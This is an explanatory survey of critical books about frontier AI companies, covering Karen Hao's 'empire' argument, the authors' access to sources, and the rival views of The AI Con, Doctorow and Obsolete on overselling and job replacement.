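# Critical books about AI companies: what they say about scale, labour and secrecy, and how well the evidence holds

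## The books, their authors and what they had access to

Since 2024, journalists and scholars have published several books about the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of the authors think these companies hold too much power and answer to too few people for it. They disagree about what the power consists of and what drives the people who hold it. Their access to the companies also differed greatly, which affects what each book can establish. OpenAI refused to cooperate with one author, while the head of Google DeepMind spoke with another for more than thirty hours.

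### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. American Affairs lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as the major ones. Their work starts with training data, which is the text, images, code and human judgements a model learns from. Labs copy much of this from the public web, license some of it, and pay people to write more. They also buy or rent compute, the processing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations or in chips and hours.

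A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After repeating this over trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Scaling means improving models by training them with more compute, more data and more parameters. It explains most of the industry's demand for chips and electricity. The authors disagree about whether the labs had any real alternative.

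After this stage, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions, and it will reproduce abuse as readily as advice. So the labs pay people, usually through contractors, to label, write, rank or filter material, which is collectively called data work. One important use of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the lab trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the first model until its answers earn higher predicted ratings. The lab then sells access through chatbot subscriptions or by charging other firms each time their software calls the model. American Affairs describes a dense layer of start-ups around the labs, many of which build tools on the labs' models.

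Penguin, which publishes Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* in Britain, says that AI depends on scarce high-end chips, enormous amounts of data and people across the Global South who clean that data for "sweatshop wages", and that it brings a steep rise in demand for energy and water. Critics call this extraction, meaning that the companies take data, labour, land, water or energy from people who gain little in return. The term is an accusation, and since every employer uses labour and every factory uses power, a critic who makes it has to show who gained what in the particular case.

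Several labs say they are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions of it differ. OpenAI's, as quoted by Australian Book Review, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". CJR (2025), Columbia University's journalism review, gives the looser common usage, a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task. A system that did most paid office work but failed at some cognitive task nobody pays for could count as AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under the other. Hao's American publisher complains that OpenAI is racing towards an end that "not even they can define".

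### OpenAI in outline, and its critics

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, which let it raise money from investors. A group of its executives and researchers later left and founded Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It became the fastest-growing consumer application in Silicon Valley's history, according to *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review of Hao's book for The Nation. A year after the release, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, for reasons the authors dispute, and he was back within a week. Demis Hassabis and two cofounders started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014.

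Two camps outside the AI labs, which often distrust each other, had been arguing about the labs for years before the books came out. The AI safety community includes researchers, funders and campaigners who worry mainly about catastrophic risks such as losing control of advanced AI. A large part of its early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The AI ethics community worries mainly about present harms such as bias, exploitation and concentrated power. The camp an author is closer to is a fair guide to what the book treats as a danger.

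### The main books

The forerunners are Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), which traces AI back to its raw materials and workers, and *Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, which describes the hidden human labour behind AI. Neither is a company history. Later authors kept many of these concerns, but most organised their books around named firms and executives.

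The first of these books was *Supremacy* (2024), by the Bloomberg journalist Parmy Olson, about the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind. Three more appeared within about a week of each other in May 2025. The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, and two books about OpenAI, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, came out on the same day. Hao trained as a mechanical engineer and had been an AI editor at MIT Technology Review, and Hagey is a Wall Street Journal reporter. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had already written a biography of the central banker Alan Greenspan, published one of Demis Hassabis in March 2026. In *Obsolete*, the journalist Garrison Lovely writes for readers who want to know whether AI is a bubble or a threat, and tries to answer both camps of critics. Kevin Roose, a technology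 columnist at the New York Times for a decade, published *The AGI Chronicles*, which covers all three leading labs, in autumn 2026.

| Book and author | Published | Companies covered | Access | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Supremacy*, Olson | 2024 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Years of covering the technology sector | Founders who promised to build AI for everyone's benefit ended up serving a commercial race |
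| *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna | 13 May 2025 | The industry as a whole | The industry's public claims | "AI" is a marketing term that hides ordinary automation and concentrates power |
| *Empire of AI*, Hao | 20 May 2025 | OpenAI | About 300 interviewees, over 90 of them from OpenAI; memos and Slack messages; no company cooperation | AI companies behave like colonial empires |
| *The Optimist*, Hagey | 20 May 2025 | OpenAI | More than 200 interviews; Altman cooperated | Altman's gift for persuasion and deal-making carried OpenAI to the front |
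| *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby | March 2026 | Google DeepMind | Over thirty hours with Hassabis; also rivals, mentors and an estranged cofounder | Hassabis wants scientific enlightenment and may be unable to contain what he builds |
| *Obsolete*, Lovely | 2026 | The industry as a whole | An independent journalist outside the companies | The industry is racing to replace people, and the public can stop it |
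| *The AGI Chronicles*, Roose | 6 October 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Over 150 interviews with insiders; unpublished documents and memos | A handful of companies raced to build something that some of their own people feared |

Olson won the Financial Times Business Book of the Year award in 2024. Hao won the National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award. Mallaby won the Financial Times award on 2 December 2026 and was the first author to win it twice, as Talking Biz News reported in *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year*.

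### What access did to each account

OpenAI let Hao visit its offices in 2019, when the company still presented itself as an idealistic and open nonprofit. Cadwalladr (2026) writes in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* that Hao was alarmed at what she found. Her profile of the company appeared in MIT Technology Review in February 2020. According to Deck, OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. When she was writing the book, the company's communications team invited her to interview employees at the San Francisco headquarters, then withdrew the invitation. Altman later criticised the book on social media.

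Hao worked without OpenAI's cooperation. She interviewed more than 90 of its current and former executives and employees, along with dozens of competitors and critics, and collected internal memos and Slack messages. The resulting inside history is detailed but probably skewed, since people who talk to a reporter against their employer's wishes are not a random sample of the staff. By refusing to take part, OpenAI's leaders also gave up the chance to put their version of disputed episodes into the book. The refusal mattered much less for the rest of Hao's reporting, because she did not need OpenAI's permission to meet a refugee in Colombia who labelled data on gig-work platforms, or activists in Chile and Uruguay who opposed new data centres. Deck finds Hao's claims strongest in this reporting, where they are rooted in places and people, and complains that she often loses sight of her argument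 about empire when she returns to office intrigue.

Hagey's book, *The Optimist*, began as a profile of Altman that she and Berber Jin published in the Wall Street Journal in spring 2023, according to *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* in the Washington Free Beacon. Her British publisher gives the number of interviews as more than 200, and another description of the book gives it as more than 250, including interviews with Altman's family, friends, teachers and mentors. Tim Wu wrote in his New York Times review that Altman had cooperated with the book. Powerful acquaintances also spoke on the record, including the investor Peter Thiel, who told Hagey that "we should treat him as more of a messiah figure", according to Kirkus Reviews.

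This kind of cooperation gives an author access to the subject's childhood and early career, which Hao could report only from outside. It also raises the suspicion that the author treated the subject kindly in return. That suspicion looks weak in Hagey's case. Publishers Weekly highlights her account in *The Optimist* of how Altman narrowly avoided being pushed out of his first company, Loopt, over allegations that he had helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code. An authorised portrait would probably have passed over that quickly or left it out.

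Mallaby had the closest access. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, reports the thirty-odd hours of conversation with Hassabis and says Mallaby also interviewed professional rivals, academic mentors, business partners and an estranged cofounder. The Council employs Mallaby, so its enthusiasm for the result counts for little. Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power." Long conversations with Hassabis are a good way to learn how he understands his own motives, but the rivals and the estranged cofounder are more useful witnesses to whether he is right about them.

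Mallaby interviewed Hassabis while he was still chief executive and had a company to run and a reputation to protect. Hassabis gave up the post in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes the change as part of a larger restructuring that followed delayed models and a string of prominent departures. Mallaby's book came out five months before Hassabis stepped down, so it could not cover any of these events.

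Roose interviewed insiders at all three companies and had unpublished company documents, and his publisher promises new details on the disagreements that led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI. He largely needed such sources because much of the conflict he covers took place in private. According to NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), he reminds readers that the executives behind the technology have been fighting for a decade or more over whether AI could escape its makers. CJR reported that in 2025 he was already warning that nearly everyone underestimated AGI, so he did not come to the subject as a sceptic. His view is far from that of Bender and Hanna, who regard talk of machine intelligence as salesmanship.

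Olson had the more ordinary access of a reporter who had covered technology companies for years. Beat reporters usually know many people slightly and don't depend much on any of them, which suits a book about a rivalry better than a biography. Bender and Hanna needed no access, because their book is about what the companies say in public. They developed it alongside a podcast in which they critique such claims. Their method can show that a claim is inflated, but not whether the executive who made it believed it. Lovely also draws on what the industry's leaders have openly said they want. In an endorsement on his website, the broadcaster Krystal Ball makes this the selling point, saying that the men spending trillions to replace workers have "been telling everyone who will listen."

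The interview counts on the book jackets are hard to compare. Hao's 300 interviews include data workers and activists on several continents as well as OpenAI staff, while Roose's 150 cover three labs. Although OpenAI shut Hao out, she may well have spoken to more OpenAI people than Roose did.

### Anonymous sources and leaked messages

Much of what these authors report about the inside of a lab comes from unnamed sources. These sources have good reasons to stay anonymous, because some still work there and others may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids current or former employees to criticise the company. But a reader who does not know who the source is cannot tell whether the person left after a quarrel, works for a rival, or holds shares that a bad story would make less valuable. Reporters guard against this by looking for a second source, which helps only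 if the second person did not get the story from the first. Hao and Hagey drew largely on the same sources, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The anonymity of sources matters more for some claims than for others. Hao describes two company retreats at which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence. Many colleagues could confirm or deny that. She also reports that Sutskever worried to colleagues that someone might cut off his hand and use it on a palm scanner to reach the company's secrets. Fewer people could have heard that remark, and whether it comes across as a joke or a serious security concern depends on how they remember his tone.

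Leaked messages and memos are better evidence in one respect, because they record what somebody wrote on a given day. But someone chose which ones to pass on to the author. A Slack message may lack the conversation before it, and an executive's memo to the whole staff is written partly for effect.

Outside readers can check a claim based on a public document, even when the document is wrong, but they have no comparable way to check what a former employee remembers from a meeting. The best-known mistake in *Empire of AI*, which overstated a Chilean data centre's water use by a factor of 1,000, came from an error in a government document. Andy Masley and other readers checked the figure, and Hao corrected it.

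## AI companies as empires: Karen Hao's argument

Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that OpenAI and its rivals have become a modern form of colonial empire. In her account, they grow rich and powerful by taking resources and labour from people who have little say, and they justify this by promising progress for everyone. She explains what she means by empire in a passage from the book on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page. The European colonial powers, she writes, seized resources that were not theirs and made the people they subjugated work them. They justified this by spreading ideas of their own superiority, and pointed to rival empires as a reason to go further.

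Hao told Jessica Washington (2026) of The Intercept that she had originally planned a book about parallels between the AI industry and colonialism. She then realised that OpenAI had made many of the choices she wanted to explain, including the turn to very large language models. This may be why, as Deck complained, the book so often turns from the imperial argument to company history.

### Where the comparison came from

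*The Costs of Connection* (2019), by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, was one of the first works to propose "data colonialism", the idea that companies appropriate the records of people's daily lives much as colonial powers appropriated land. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* added minerals and labour to the list of things taken. Crawford wrote about a lithium mine, Amazon's warehouses and image collections that researchers assembled without consent. She also likened Google's method of synchronising its computers' clocks to colonial efforts to control time. Hao, then an editor at MIT Technology Review, praised Crawford's book.

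In April 2022 Hao introduced a series called "AI Colonialism" with the essay *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* in MIT Technology Review. She had read *The Costs of Connection* while travelling through Spanish cities that Columbus had passed through on his way to and from the Americas. She attributed the comparison between AI and colonialism to a growing number of scholars, and the magazine linked to earlier work on the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa and on "decolonial AI". *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, an academic paper about machine learning, calls poorer countries the "majority world" because most people live there.

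Two of the four parts in the series described harm from surveillance cameras in South Africa and from data-labelling firms that recruited in Venezuela during its economic collapse. The other two described resistance by ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia and by an Indigenous couple in New Zealand who were taking back control of their community's data to revive the Māori language. The series predated ChatGPT, and frontier labs were not its main subject. Hao therefore first drew the colonial pattern from a much wider industry, and she has to show in the book that it fits OpenAI in particular.

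Hao told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that she first thought of the whole industry as one empire, but in the book she treats each company as its own empire. The change matters because the British, French and Dutch empires each claimed to be morally better than the others and used that claim to justify taking more. Hao sees the same habit in AI companies that insist they must win because otherwise a worse competitor will.

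The comparison has since spread beyond technology journalism. When Pope Leo XIV warned in 2026 that AI risked becoming a new form of colonialism, Michigan Public (2026) presented Hao as one of the writers who had been making that criticism for years.

### The four features

Hao usually lists four features that AI companies share with empires. In an interview with Mercy Kuo (2025), *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, she listed five, counting competition between empires separately from the belief in a civilising mission.

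Hao says the companies first lay claim to resources that belong to other people. The main one is data, including writing and artwork that labs copied without credit or payment, and personal material such as photographs that people put on Flickr without imagining they would train an image generator. The others are the land, energy and water that data centres need. Her chief example is a Google project in Chile that residents opposed because it would draw on their drinking water. Mahelona, one of the people behind the Māori language project, draws the closest colonial parallel in a passage on Goodreads' *Empire of AI Quotes*: the old empires took land from Indigenous communities and made them buy it back on restrictive terms, while technology companies collect people's data almost for free and sell it back to them as a service.

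Unlike taking a field, however, copying a photograph leaves the owner with the original. People lose control over their work or the income from it, and this loss is easiest to see among artists. Christopher Newfield (2025), in *How Do We Escape Today's AI?*, retells Hao's account of Hollywood concept artists who raised money from the public to travel to Washington in May 2023. They meant to testify that companies had trained image generators on their work and were selling a replacement for it, but Altman's testimony took their place on the schedule.

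The second feature is the exploitation of labour. Hao's examples are people in Kenya and Venezuela who labelled data or filtered violent text for very low pay. She adds that OpenAI defines its goal, AGI, as outperforming people at paid work. In her view, the industry therefore weakens workers both when it builds the product and when it sells it. Newfield describes this as exploiting cheap, unprotected labour to build a machine that will replace skilled labour.

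Hao also treats the pay gap as a sign of hierarchy, which she considers the core of empire. She told Hendrix that only ideology could explain why OpenAI gave researchers million-dollar packages while a content worker in Kenya earned $2 an hour. That goes too far, because scarcity explains much of the gap, whether or not it makes the gap fair. Far fewer people can do the researcher's job, and companies bid against each other for those who can.

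Her third feature is control over the production of knowledge. She told Bernard Leong, in *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, that people underestimate this one most of the four. Companies employ or fund most AI researchers. Hao told the Turkish news site Bianet that legal and communications departments review what those researchers publish, and that people who raise concerns in public risk their jobs. The book's main example is Google's firing of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. By 2020 industry was producing 91 percent of the best-performing models, a figure Jodi Dean cites from the book in *Missing from the Future* (2026). When technology executives spoke to senators in September 2023, the researcher Deborah Raji was the only academic there without financial ties to the industry or to those who warn of catastrophe.

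Hao's best argument on this point is that outsiders cannot tell whether a high exam score from most commercial models reflects ability or memory. A test shows that a model can solve new problems only if the questions were not in its training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. Hao writes that OpenAI itself never thoroughly checked whether the training data for GPT-4, its 2023 model, included the test questions. The argument is strong for exams whose answers are on the internet, but it does not apply when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before.

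Hao is less persuasive when she says that funding determined which kind of AI survived. Early researchers divided into symbolists, who wanted to write human knowledge into machines as rules, and connectionists, who wanted machines to learn from data. Hao told Carody Culver (2026), in *Age of the tech empires*, that the industry's funding left the symbolists short of support and distorted the field. But she also says in the interview that the funding followed a 2012 breakthrough, when three connectionists built a system that recognised images more accurately than any before it, so investors were at least partly backing something that worked.

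The last feature is the civilising mission. Colonial powers said they were bringing progress to the people they ruled, and OpenAI says its mission is to benefit all of humanity. This kind of justification also needs an enemy. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly to stop Google from controlling the technology, and American companies now usually present China as the enemy. Hao cites a 2024 article in which Altman described the future of AI as a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian version. She replies that the companies themselves make decisions in an authoritarian way, giving the people affected no vote.

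Hao's case is stronger as a whole than feature by feature, because she explains how the parts support each other. She describes power over knowledge, resources and influence as a loop. A lab that dominates research shapes what the public and politicians believe about AI. Those beliefs bring it money, chips, data and land, which let it hire the researchers who will produce the next results. On her account, a lab can concentrate power even if its founders meant well.

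### AGI as a shared belief

In Hao's account, belief in AGI unites the industry. Scientists do not agree on what human intelligence is, so nobody can say exactly what would count as matching it. Executives can therefore describe AGI in whatever way suits the listener. Hao gave the following examples to Jessica Washington and to the climate news outlet Drilled.

| Audience | What AGI is, in Hao's account | What the description is for |
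|---|---|---|
| Consumers | A wonderful digital assistant, or a friend | Selling subscriptions |
| Chief executives | An employee they can buy as a service | Selling to employers |
| Microsoft | A system that can generate $100 billion | Setting terms between the two companies |
| Congress | A cure for cancer and an end to poverty and climate change | Keeping regulation away |

Only the Microsoft example, which Hao recalls from a report in The Information, clearly uses a different definition. A system that outperformed people at most paid work could also be an assistant, replace an employee and help to cure cancer. When Altman promises one of these things to consumers and another to Congress, he is changing the sales pitch more than the meaning of the term. The contract with Microsoft is better evidence for Hao because it defines the term by a sum of money, which doesn't measure what the machine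 can do.

Hao expected to find that talk of AGI was mostly marketing, but her reporting changed her mind. She told Drilled about employees who at first said they did not really believe in AGI but liked the salary and the computing resources, and who later became complete believers. She thinks that people cannot repeat claims about AGI every day without coming to believe them, and that their beliefs drift towards whatever brings them more wealth and power.

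A sincere belief in AGI can do more for a company than a slogan can, because it attracts researchers who want to do more than improve advertising. Tibor Dessewffy explains in *Too early to tell*, a long review of the book, that the belief also changes how these researchers judge harm. To someone certain that AGI will arrive and benefit everyone, an underpaid worker or a drained aquifer looks like a temporary harm on the way to an enormous good. The further off that good is, the harder it is for anyone to check whether it justifies the harm.

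Hao divides believers in AGI into "boomers", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and says that both conclude that their own side must control it. Many people who fear catastrophe, however, want nobody to build AGI. Outside the companies, its appeal is closer to wishful thinking. Guillermo de Haro's *How AI Companies Became Empires* reports that Hao compares AGI to the mirror in the Harry Potter books that shows people what they most desire.

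In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao calls the quest for AGI "a faith-based idea". This is the weakest part of her account. Dessewffy complains that she never seriously assesses whether AGI is technically plausible, so anyone who takes it seriously tends to look naive or manipulative. De Haro points out that employees see prototypes the public never sees, so they may believe in AGI because of what they have seen the systems do.

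Hao cites a 2025 survey in which, as she describes it, 75 percent of AI researchers did not think the field was on the path to AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then, and an opinion survey could not have settled the question anyway. The term "AGI" could refer to something real despite being vague, just as recessions put people out of work even though economists disagree about how to define them.

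### Objections to the comparison

Hao has acknowledged from the start that AI companies sign contracts with people rather than conquering them as empires did. She wrote in 2022 that saying the AI industry repeats colonial violence would diminish past suffering, and that the industry neither seizes land as the conquistadors did nor relies on mass slavery. In the book she repeats that the companies do not engage in "the same overt violence and brutality". She argues that the resemblance lies in the structure, meaning who takes, who bears the burden, who decides, and what story justifies the arrangement. Reviewers disagree about how literally to read this. Newfield thinks she means "empire" literally, de Haro calls it a structural comparison, and Hao herself uses the word "metaphor".

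The reply works well for data. Most people whose writing or photographs trained a model never signed a contract with the lab, so it makes little sense to say that they agreed. It works less well for labour, because force stopped people in colonial economies from simply refusing. Chatham House's *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (2023) says that colonisers suppressed and controlled populations so that they could go on extracting. A critic who removes force from the comparison has to say what now keeps people in a bad bargain. Hao's answer for data workers is desperation, which is real, but a desperate person who takes a job is in a different position from a conquered one. Dessewffy says that exploitation alone does not describe the Venezuelan workers' situation, since the work also gave them limited control over their lives.

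Hao's historical parallel is the British East India Company. She told Hendrix that it began with trade that generally benefited both sides, turned economic leverage in India into political leverage, and finally ruled much of the subcontinent with the Crown's support. The example shows that contracts and empire can coexist. But the Company also had an army, which Hao's summary omits, and its victory at Plassey in 1757 opened the way to its control of Bengal. OpenAI has no comparable force. Dessewffy notes that this is the book's only explicit historical parallel and that Hao only sketches it.

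Another objection is that Hao blames AI companies for what capitalism does everywhere. Dessewffy argues that the industry exploited global economic inequality and sometimes made it worse, but did not create it. Dean, writing from the left, accepts Hao's evidence but attributes what it shows to "predatory tech lords" looking for new ways to accumulate capital, an explanation that needs no theory of empire. Hao partly concedes the objection, telling Bianet that AI companies outsource their dirtiest work as many other industries do. But in her view, people who buy a shirt know that somebody made it, while few users of a chatbot realise that it depended on human labour.

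That difference concerns what customers know, and it would not make the companies empires. Hao has two better answers. First, she argues that some of the harm follows from a choice particular to these labs. They need so many people to read abusive material because they train their models on a huge and badly filtered copy of the internet, and she says a different approach would not require this. Second, she argues that the profit motive explains only half of what the companies do. She describes colonialism as a fusion of capitalism and ideology, and she thinks belief in AGI supplies the ideology.

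Host countries may also gain from the investment. Hao accepts that many developing countries want data centres because they expect economic opportunity. She told Culver that some of their governments do not realise how much of their natural resources they are giving up. Others know this and still agree, she says, because colonialism taught them that they must open their resources to richer powers to matter.

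This is a poor answer because it treats a government that refuses a data centre as resisting empire and one that accepts as having absorbed a colonial mentality, which leaves no way to accept for good reasons. Hao's argument is stronger when she looks at the terms of the exchange. Speaking to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, she attacked the habit of calling poor countries "data rich", as if they could trade data for a say in decisions. Colonies commonly exported raw materials and bought back finished goods, and a country that supplies data, minerals and cheap labour and then pays for the model is in a similar position. Whether a particular country loses by the deal depends on the taxes, wages and services it receives and on how much water and electricity it gives up. It also depends on who inside the country receives the benefits, since the officials who sign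 the agreement rarely run short of drinking water themselves.

### What "empire" predicts that "monopoly" does not

Hao told Culver that people should stop thinking of these companies as just businesses and treat them as political actors. The word "empire" is useful because it leads to different expectations from "large monopoly" in several respects.

In their drive to expand, the labs look much more like empires than like textbook monopolies, which produce less than a competitive market would in order to keep prices high. Empires keep expanding, partly from conviction and partly from fear of their rivals. Hao cites Altman's aim of building 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, at a cost that he put at $10 trillion. That is roughly 45 times New York City's average power use of about 5.5 gigawatts. But ordinary companies also overbuild when each is afraid of being left behind, as railway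 companies did in the nineteenth century. Disappointing profits would be a better test of the comparison, because a business should then cut back, while believers in AGI should go on building for as long as anyone will lend them the money.

"Monopoly" and "empire" also imply different remedies. If monopoly is the problem, more competitors should help. If Hao is right, competition between empires drives them to take resources, and breaking up OpenAI would only create more empires. Anthropic's history supports her, since people who left OpenAI founded it as a new competitor and demand for chips and electricity grew. De Haro mentions antitrust action as a possible response to Hao's argument, but by Hao's reasoning it would do little without limits on what the companies may take.

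Hao would rather redistribute power through independent research, stronger labour rights, openness about training data and smaller models that communities control. In August 2026 she told Ajeet Mahale, in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability fuels resource extraction*, that AI could be "decolonial" only if it was local. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* calls her plan "a little rudimentary". The plan reminds Dean of early promises that the web would spread power widely, when in fact billionaires ended up owning much of it. Dessewffy sees a tension in her argument, because the better she shows that the companies' power sustains itself, the harder it is to see who could carry out her reforms.

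Calling AI companies empires also suggests that the burdens they impose should fall along old colonial lines, whereas a company that merely wants to save money would go wherever labour is cheap or people are easy to ignore. The evidence is mixed. Kenya and Venezuela are former colonies, but Chatham House mentions prisoners in Finland being offered work for less than $2 an hour. Hao says that data centres in the United States mostly go to rural communities with little economic or political power. Weak bargaining power explains all of these locations, including those that colonial history does not.

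Empires also govern, usually with a state behind them. Hao told Hendrix that Silicon Valley and the American government were forming an alliance in which each used the other to expand, and she saw OpenAI's offers to build AI infrastructure for foreign governments as part of it. The alliance has been uneasy. Dean describes how the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after the company resisted some military and surveillance uses of its models. The dispute shows that the state can still act against one of these companies, but it does not refute the comparison with empires, because the British Crown eventually took over the East India Company.

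Hao told Drilled that empires always seem inevitable but always fall because people revolt against them. In January 2026 she said that protests had blocked more than $60 billion of data centre projects, and that she hoped such pressure would shrink the companies from empires into ordinary businesses. The protests give her some reason for hope, but they don't fit her analogy well, since people under colonial rule could rarely stop an imperial project by knocking on doors and handing out flyers.

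## Oversold product or replacement for workers: The AI Con and Obsolete

Hao leaves open whether the labs can build what they promise. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* that the promise is mostly salesmanship, while Garrison Lovely argues in *Obsolete* that the companies mean it and may succeed. All three distrust the industry, but they disagree about what the public should do. Exposing the systems might prevent most of the harm if they don't work, but if they do, employers will keep buying them despite critics' ridicule.

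### Bender and Hanna: AI as a sales term

Bender and Hanna start with the term "artificial intelligence", which they say companies use to sell many kinds of ordinary automation, from pattern recognition to chatbots, as if they were one technology with something like a mind. Bender (2026) has since made the same point about programs that play chess, translate or predict how proteins fold. She says these are "all separate systems", each with its own purpose, whereas a single machine that did all of this would seem able to learn anything.

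*The AI Con* describes a chatbot as a machine that generates text resembling its training data. People mistake this text for thought because, until recently, fluent language always came from somebody who meant something by it. Bender and Hanna prefer the term "conversation simulator", which might make a hospital manager more cautious about letting one answer patients' questions.

In their account, exaggerated claims about AI lead investors to put their money into a few firms, and politicians to turn to those firms for advice because they seem to understand the technology. The claims also give employers and governments an excuse to replace a human service with something cheaper. For example, a council short of money can dismiss its housing advisers, install a chatbot and call the cut modernisation.

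Bender and Hanna expect this to make jobs worse rather than abolish many of them outright, because employers use the software to watch people more closely and speed up their work, and leave them to correct its mistakes without extra pay. A translator, for example, might now correct machine translations at a lower rate than they used to earn for translating.

Bender and Hanna apply the same suspicion to warnings that AI could kill everyone. According to a review in the Australian magazine Inside Story, they see such warnings as another way to talk up the technology and distract people from present harms. They still held this view when Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) called the panel the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism".

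The AI Con recommends first asking what exactly a company is automating, why, and how anyone tested it. It calls for companies to disclose their data and test results, and it supports collective bargaining and stronger rights over data. It also recommends "strategic refusal", declining to use a system when the evidence for it is poor or when it conflicts with the values of the people it would affect. A union or a school can start on much of this without a new law. The book recommends ridicule too, and Jerry Lawson complained in a review for LLRX, a site for legal researchers, that the book often prefers "snark over substance".

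### Doctorow: why the companies have to oversell

Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer who works with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the companies oversell AI. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, published in June 2026, he tries to explain why they need to.

His explanation in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) starts from share prices. A share is a claim on future earnings, so investors pay much more for a company that they expect to grow. Suppose they want a 10 percent return and the company pays $10 a share every year. The share is worth $100 if they expect the payment to stay the same, and $200 if they expect it to rise by 5 percent a year. In this example, a technology company that has already signed up nearly everyone could lose half its value even if its earnings didn't fall. Its executives hold shares and also use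 shares to buy other companies, so they badly need a new story about growth.

The promise of replacing workers appeals to investors because the world's wage bill is so large. It also appeals to employers, who are the customers. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes Doctorow's claim that "Bosses hate paying workers, more than just about anything else." In Salon he adds that bosses suspect the business would run without them but not without their staff. He compares them to someone steering with a toy wheel, and says AI seems to offer a way to connect the wheel to the car. Investors can back the idea without believing that AI can do the work, as long as they believe that a salesman can persuade employers that it can, and that they themselves can sell out before those employers want refunds.

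Doctorow calls a person whom a machine assists a centaur, and a person who has to assist a machine a reverse centaur. He is a centaur when his car warns him that he is drifting out of his lane, because he can turn the warning off. An Amazon delivery driver who must sign into at least nine apps and accept continuous scoring by AI is a reverse centaur. According to *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (Solove, 2026), Doctorow thinks this difference explains why some workers swear by AI tools and others call them worse than useless. The happy workers chose when and how to use the tools. That probably accounts for much of the disagreement, although people also misjudge tools they chose freely.

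Doctorow wants regulation, antitrust enforcement and labour organising, and he wants the AI bubble to burst soon because it is growing. He put it at $1.4 trillion in June 2026, twice its size when he wrote the book. In *Who serves whom?*, a review for the Institute of Current World Affairs, Anna Gielas reports that he expects a major recession that will hurt people whose pensions are in index funds. He hopes to salvage an "AI residue" of cheap open models that do modest jobs such as transcription after the crash. Gielas finds little substance in his advice on how to achieve this.

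He disagrees with other critics on several points. He sees no need for a moratorium on AI, and he defends copying the web to train models, which Hao treats as taking other people's resources. He says that search engines have copied the web almost since it began, and that archives depend on the same practice.

His evidence that the product fails includes a 2025 MIT study that found no measurable effect on profits in 95 percent of commercial deployments. McKinsey (August 2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37 percent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts deployments and the other counts companies. Still, most companies in McKinsey's survey did not report any profit from AI, which makes a trillion dollars of investment harder to justify.

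### Lovely: the companies mean it

Lovely summarised his argument in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, a podcast episode with the software writer Patrick McKenzie. He said that a tiny group of people is trying to make everyone else obsolete. Almost nobody wants this, he said, but people allow it because they haven't noticed, don't think it will work or don't think they can stop it. Lovely says that it might work and that people can stop it.

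Lovely also begins by objecting to a term. In an excerpt from his first chapter, *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, he keeps "artificial intelligence" but rejects "artificial general intelligence", because he thinks the second term makes people argue about whether a machine thinks like a human. He calls the labour-producing machine that the labs want to build the Obsoleting Machine, and the effort to build it the Obsoleting Project.

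Earlier machines did only part of the work. A farm with a tractor still needed a driver, and the farmer could afford to pay him well because he could now plough far more land. Lovely's machine would also drive the tractor. If a machine could do any job for $5 an hour, employers would have little reason to pay a person more, and companies can build machines faster than families can raise workers. Lovely told McKenzie that "output goes to the moon and wages crater", though he added that it would not be quite that simple.

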